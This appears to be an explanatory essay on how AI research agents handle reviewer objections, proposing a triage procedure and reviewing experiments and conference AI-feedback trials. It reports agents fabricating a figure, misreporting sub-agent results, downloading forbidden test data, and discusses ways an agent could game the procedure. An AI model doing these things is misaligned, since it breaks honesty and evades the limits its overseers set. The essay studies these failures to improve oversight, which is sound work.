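A research agent given a list of objections has to decide which to believe and what to do about each. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, part of the CRUX project, shows how these decisions can go wrong even when the reviews are good.

### What two agents did with their reviews

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could consult a reviewing copy of the model and the three outside tools. The reviews contained much of what the agents needed to know. One agent was studying whether developers can adjust a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights. Its self-review called the chosen traits "hand-picked", and the human expert later made the same criticism. The other agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm was meant to go off when new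 data made the predictions less accurate. The agent tried six statistics, none of which worked well, and concluded that nothing inside the model would help. Its self-review objected that six failures did not establish that conclusion, and the expert called the same inference "a huge leap".

The reviews presented these basic flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents responded to the serious objections mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The expert who graded the personality paper found it so heavily hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

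Both agents had the resources to do more, since each finished with over half of its model credits unspent. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although about 110 hours remained before the original deadline.

Some objections led to new experiments. After a self-review gave the personality paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger follow-up tests that the review had asked for. It also compared its method with a rival given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agents could act on requests for specific tests, but they handled objections to a paper's premise badly.

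Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program and saw many of the same failures. Three runs on two questions are too few to show how common the problem is. The task required a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper on TabPFN. Still, the runs show that an agent can receive correct objections and make little use of them.

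### A procedure for handling objections

The following procedure uses objections to guide the work. It builds on SIBYL's rule that a critic's objection must lead to either a task or a limit on what the paper claims.

1. Confirm that the reviewed draft is current. Store a fingerprint of the reviewed file with the review, so that a program can tell whether the draft has changed. If it has, check that the objection still applies.
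2. Keep each review as the tool produced it, including comments that later turn out to be wrong.
3. Split the reviews into individual objections and merge duplicates. Two objections are duplicates if the same evidence would settle both. Don't treat the number of tools that raised an objection as a vote, because AI reviewers share errors.
4. Check each objection against the paper, then against the data and code. If it is wrong, record the passage or file that refutes it.
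5. Grade the threat to the main claim. If the objection is right, is the main claim false, weaker or unaffected? Use the answer instead of the reviewer's severity label.
6. Assign an experiment, a correction or a narrower claim, starting with the objections that could make the main claim false. Before running an experiment, write down which result would answer the objection and which would confirm it.
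7. Close the objection only when evidence answers it or the claim has changed. A caveat in the limitations section is not enough if the abstract still makes the original claim. Nor is a new review that fails to mention the problem.
8. Keep scores out of decisions about which drafts to keep, and don't show them to the agent. A developer can monitor them and treat a sharp drop as a reason to read the review. A rise in score closes nothing.

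The CRUX agents narrowed their claims too readily, so an agent that narrows a claim should then compare it with the original research question. If the paper no longer answers that question, the agent should try another approach or report that the project has failed. For example, the TabPFN agent could have answered its reviewer by claiming only that six particular statistics had failed. This would have been accurate, but the task was to build a working alarm, and narrowing the claim would not have helped to build one.

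The developer also has to decide what counts as a sharp drop. Suppose that reviewing the same draft repeatedly gives scores with a standard deviation of s. The difference between the scores of two equally good drafts then has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so if the noise is roughly normal, a drop of more than

2 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

will happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If s is half a point, the alert should go off at a drop of about 1.4 points. Averaging four reviews of each draft would halve this threshold, provided their random errors are independent.

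### One objection over several rounds

An objection with no deadline can go unaddressed, as it did in SIBYL's project on feature absorption, in which one feature of a sparse autoencoder takes over part of another's role. By the eighth of the project's 11 rounds, SIBYL had recommended nine times in its notes on its own work that it write a script to compare the numbers in the paper with the source data. Wang and colleagues report that the paper by then contained a fabricated figure of 12.3% for a quantity that was 0.0% in the raw data. SIBYL's internal score had been stuck at around 6.5 out of 10 and did not reveal the false number.

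After round 8, SIBYL's plan required the check before any further writing. The check would take an hour and a half and no GPU time. Round 9 went into new experiments instead, and the score rose to 7.0. In round 10, the paper contained more errors. Five of seven confidence intervals did not include their own estimates, the paper gave three conflicting values for one rate, and its headline ratio of 4.1 was out of date. The score fell back to 6.5.

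SIBYL finally built the script in round 11, and 51 of its 53 checks passed. SIBYL corrected the intervals, cut the headline ratio to 2.7 and found that the three conflicting rates came from different experimental conditions.

The procedure would have reduced the nine recommendations to the single objection that nobody had checked the paper's numbers against the data. Comparing the 12.3% figure with the raw data would have confirmed this objection. It was serious because a wrong number could change the headline result, and the script would have been the assigned correction. The new ratio of 2.7 changes the paper's claim, so that part of the objection could be closed. The two failed checks would stay open until SIBYL fixed or explained them.

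The score was only partly useful. It rose in round 9 despite the unchecked numbers, and it fell in round 10, when new errors appeared. But the half-point drop was small and might not have triggered an alert.

Even a perfect result from the script would have shown only that the paper matched its source data. In SIBYL's failed replication, supposedly separate runs had produced identical files, and a paper that accurately reported the copied results could have passed. Addressing the objection about identical files required a different check, on how SIBYL had produced them.

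### Did lower scores lead to different work?

Wang and colleagues identified eight cases in SIBYL's records where a problem clearly changed later work, usually in the next round and never more than three rounds later. They marked these cases by hand, and the count doesn't show what share of useful objections SIBYL acted on.

Wang and colleagues also ran a broader audit of 37 action plans from 12 project records. The audit covered SIBYL's internal reviews, not the outside reviews of the 51-draft archive, which SIBYL never received. They grouped the plans by whether the internal score had changed by at least about a quarter of a point since the previous review, then counted the tasks in the next plan when the records included one.

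| Internal score | Action plans | High-severity issues per plan | Tasks in next plans | Experiments and controls | Validation and file repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 10 | 8.7 | 88 | 56 (64%) | 17 (19%) |
| Flat | 6 | 6.5 | 48 | 28 (58%) | 12 (25%) |
| Rose | 10 | 4.0 | 55 | 31 (56%) | 13 (24%) |
| No earlier score | 11 | 3.8 | 79 | 57 (72%) | 10 (13%) |

Plans made after a drop in score listed about twice as many high-severity issues as plans made after a rise. This supports using a drop as an alert. But a reviewer who finds more serious problems will usually also give a lower score, so reading the list of problems might have been enough without the score.

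Whether the score fell or rose seems to have made little difference to the kind of work that followed. Experiments and controls made up 64% of tasks after a drop and 56% after a rise. Even if every task were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about eight points, and the real uncertainty is larger because tasks in the same plan are related. The highest share of experiments, 72%, came when there was no earlier score to compare with.

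Wang and colleagues present the audit as evidence that reviews lead to action, and note that about two thirds of the tasks after a drop were experiments and controls. But a system that always planned mostly experiments would produce much the same table, whatever its reviewers wrote. Showing that an objection caused a task requires tracing that specific task back to the objection, as they did in the eight cases.

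Only four of the 270 planned tasks were mainly about claims or writing, but SIBYL's event logs suggest that it did a great deal of rewriting that the plans don't show. In the logs, one writing stage followed another 405 times, while a review led directly to an experiment 76 times. These counts may include restarted stages.

### Checking claims against the records

The step with the best evidence is checking a paper's claims against data and code. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves every query, result and version of its code. A separate audit agent can search these records and rerun analyses.

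To test the audit agent, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the research agent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with different sets of altered claims. With access to the records, an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965. (F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were altered with the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged, and its maximum is 1.) When the auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.268.

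Flagging all 50 claims would have given an F1 of 0.67, so the auditor without records must have left most of the altered claims unflagged. If at least half of its flags were right, it found fewer than about a fifth of the altered claims. Leaving claims unflagged is reasonable without evidence, but it means a clean review based on the report alone would have given little assurance that the report was accurate.

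Auditors can miss a problem when the evidence is in the records but hard to find. Queen and colleagues tested three auditors on another agent's files, and all three missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors in a paper that misrepresented its own records. Four had the paper and the code, and only one of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the saved records and the audit agent, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were tiny, and the planted errors were the kind that can be found by checking the records. The second group's other 19 findings may include real errors that nobody planted as well as false alarms.

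The audit agent also traced some suspicious predictions to test data that the research agent had downloaded despite instructions not to. The team restored the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked access to the data and reran the later rounds. Such a fix is a much better reason to close an objection than a caveat about possible leakage.

The other steps have weaker support:

| Step | Evidence | What remains an inference |
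|---|---|---|
| Confirm the draft is current | One review in SIBYL's archive described a pilot, while the latest draft claimed full runs | How often old reviews mislead an agent |
| Keep the original reviews | Conversions lose information | That keeping the originals leads to better decisions |
| Split and merge objections | Some AI reviewers already merge duplicates | That merging helps an agent set priorities |
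| Check against data and code | Planted-error tests by Queen and colleagues | That this works for objections about novelty or importance |
| Grade the threat | Jin found severity labels unreliable, and the agents of Kirgis and colleagues gave major and minor flaws similar weight | That an agent can grade threats better than its reviewers |
| Assign work | Eight traced cases in SIBYL, and AppliedScientist's record of fixing weaknesses in execution | That the work makes the final paper better |
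| Close on evidence or a changed claim | The caveats in the CRUX papers left the basic flaws in place | That a strict rule would have helped |
| Keep scores out of selection | Rewriting alone can raise scores | That hiding scores leads to better research |

Grading how seriously an objection threatens a claim may be the hardest step. Even the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed about how important a criticism was. Agreement might be higher on the narrower question of how a criticism would affect one stated claim, but nobody has measured it.

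Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Wang and colleagues propose giving several systems the same question, computing budget and amount of human help, then comparing their unsupported claims and how they handle negative results. This experiment could be adapted to test the procedure by giving some agents complete reviews and others the same reviews without scores. If both groups produced equally good papers, hiding the score would be unnecessary.

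### Feedback that people are free to ignore

Conferences have tried AI feedback on a much larger scale, with people deciding how to respond to it. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, reviewers received feedback from a system that commented on vague criticisms, questions the submission had already answered and unprofessional remarks in their reviews (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*).

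The system worked somewhat like the early steps of the procedure. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each read the paper and the review and listed comments. A third copy merged the lists, a fourth checked the comments for accuracy and removed nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that, for example, only restated the review. The system never received the reviewer's scores.

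Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. Only the reviewers and programme chairs could see the feedback. Reviewers could ignore it, and it played no part in acceptance decisions. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

That comparison slightly favours the feedback, because it leaves out about 16% of the selected reviews, mostly ones the system judged good enough already. Even if reviewers had updated none of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, which is 13 percentage points above the control group's rate. The feedback clearly caused many reviewers to revise.

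The reviewers were also selective. Those who updated their reviews adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 2.4 each, although a typical review had received three or four. Researchers who did not know which reviews had been revised found the revised ones clearer and more informative. But the trial measured the quality of reviews and the discussion that followed, not whether the papers improved. A research agent might also be much less selective than a human reviewer.

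ICML offered authors AI feedback before they submitted to the 2026 conference. The organisers report that this enabled authors to fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments before human reviewers saw the papers.

CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, has some of the most detailed rules on who may act on an AI tool's output. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) state that no AI system decides whether to accept a paper. AAAI had a similar rule for its pilot. Cox and colleagues add that a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, and that the organisers must also specify what the tool produces, who sees it, what those people should do with it and what happens when they disagree with it.

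One of the tools produces a report that assesses a paper against a rubric, to help identify papers with no realistic path to acceptance. *Papers Review Process*, on the CHI 2027 website, describes how the report would be used. If it suggests rejecting a paper early, an associate chair reads the paper alongside the report and makes an independent judgement. Two more senior people must confirm a rejection, and the ratings do not determine the outcome for papers that go on to full review. However, the August post by Cox and colleagues lists this tool as not used in CHI 2027 peer review.

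Under these rules, the tool could not reject anything, but it would still influence which papers a chair considered for early rejection, and chairs would see its assessment while forming their own. A score used as an alert for a research agent would similarly influence which drafts a developer checked and how they judged them. A developer who reads only the reviews that come with a sharp drop will miss problems in drafts whose scores stay flat, as SIBYL's did while its paper contained the false 12.3%. Reading a few randomly chosen reviews as well would reduce this risk. Developers could also make their judgement of a draft more independent by recording it before looking at the score.

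### Can an agent game the procedure?

Once a developer rewards an agent for following a procedure, Goodhart's law applies to the procedure as well. If the reward is the share of objections closed, the agent can split one trivial objection into ten, merge a serious one with a minor one or give every threat a low grade. If the reward is the number of experiments, the agent can run easy ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that systems like SIBYL may learn to optimise compliance with the process.

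Agents can optimise the score without being dishonest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented results to support a more attractive conclusion. Sub-agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. Yet a rule that rewarded closed objections would have rewarded these agents for narrowing their claims, which was honest and took little effort but left the research questions unanswered.

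A closed objection is still easier to check than a score because it should point to something that anyone with access can inspect, such as a result file, a corrected number or a changed sentence. Developers can make the objection process harder to game by not rewarding the number of closures and by having a different agent decide whether the evidence is sufficient, although two agents based on the same model may make the same mistakes.

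Planted errors provide a more direct test. A developer secretly adds a duplicate result file, an outdated table or an unsupported statistic to a copy of the project and checks whether the agent stops writing and finds the fault. Wang and colleagues recommend this but have not yet done it with SIBYL, relying instead on five kinds of failure that occurred naturally. An agent that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Agents can also learn to recognise the sorts of errors that developers plant, and the test doesn't cover weaknesses that can't be added by editing a file, such as a boring research question.

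Held-out reviewers can look for problems that the procedure missed. They should read the final draft without seeing the list of closed objections, and someone should then check their serious objections against the records. If many are correct but had been marked as closed, the agent has been closing objections too easily. This check works less well when the held-out reviewers tend to miss the same problems as the reviewers that guided the work. Reviewers also stop being held-out once the agent uses their comments for another revision.

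People can audit a random sample of closures. If 10% of closures are unjustified, the chance that a sample of 20 contains at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Auditors may fail to recognise that an objection was wrongly closed, which lowers the chance of catching the mistake. King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts, so people are not a perfect standard. In the test by Queen and colleagues, people with only the paper and code found almost none of the planted errors. Human auditors therefore need the full records and a way to search them. They should check whether the cited evidence answers the objection, not score the paper again.
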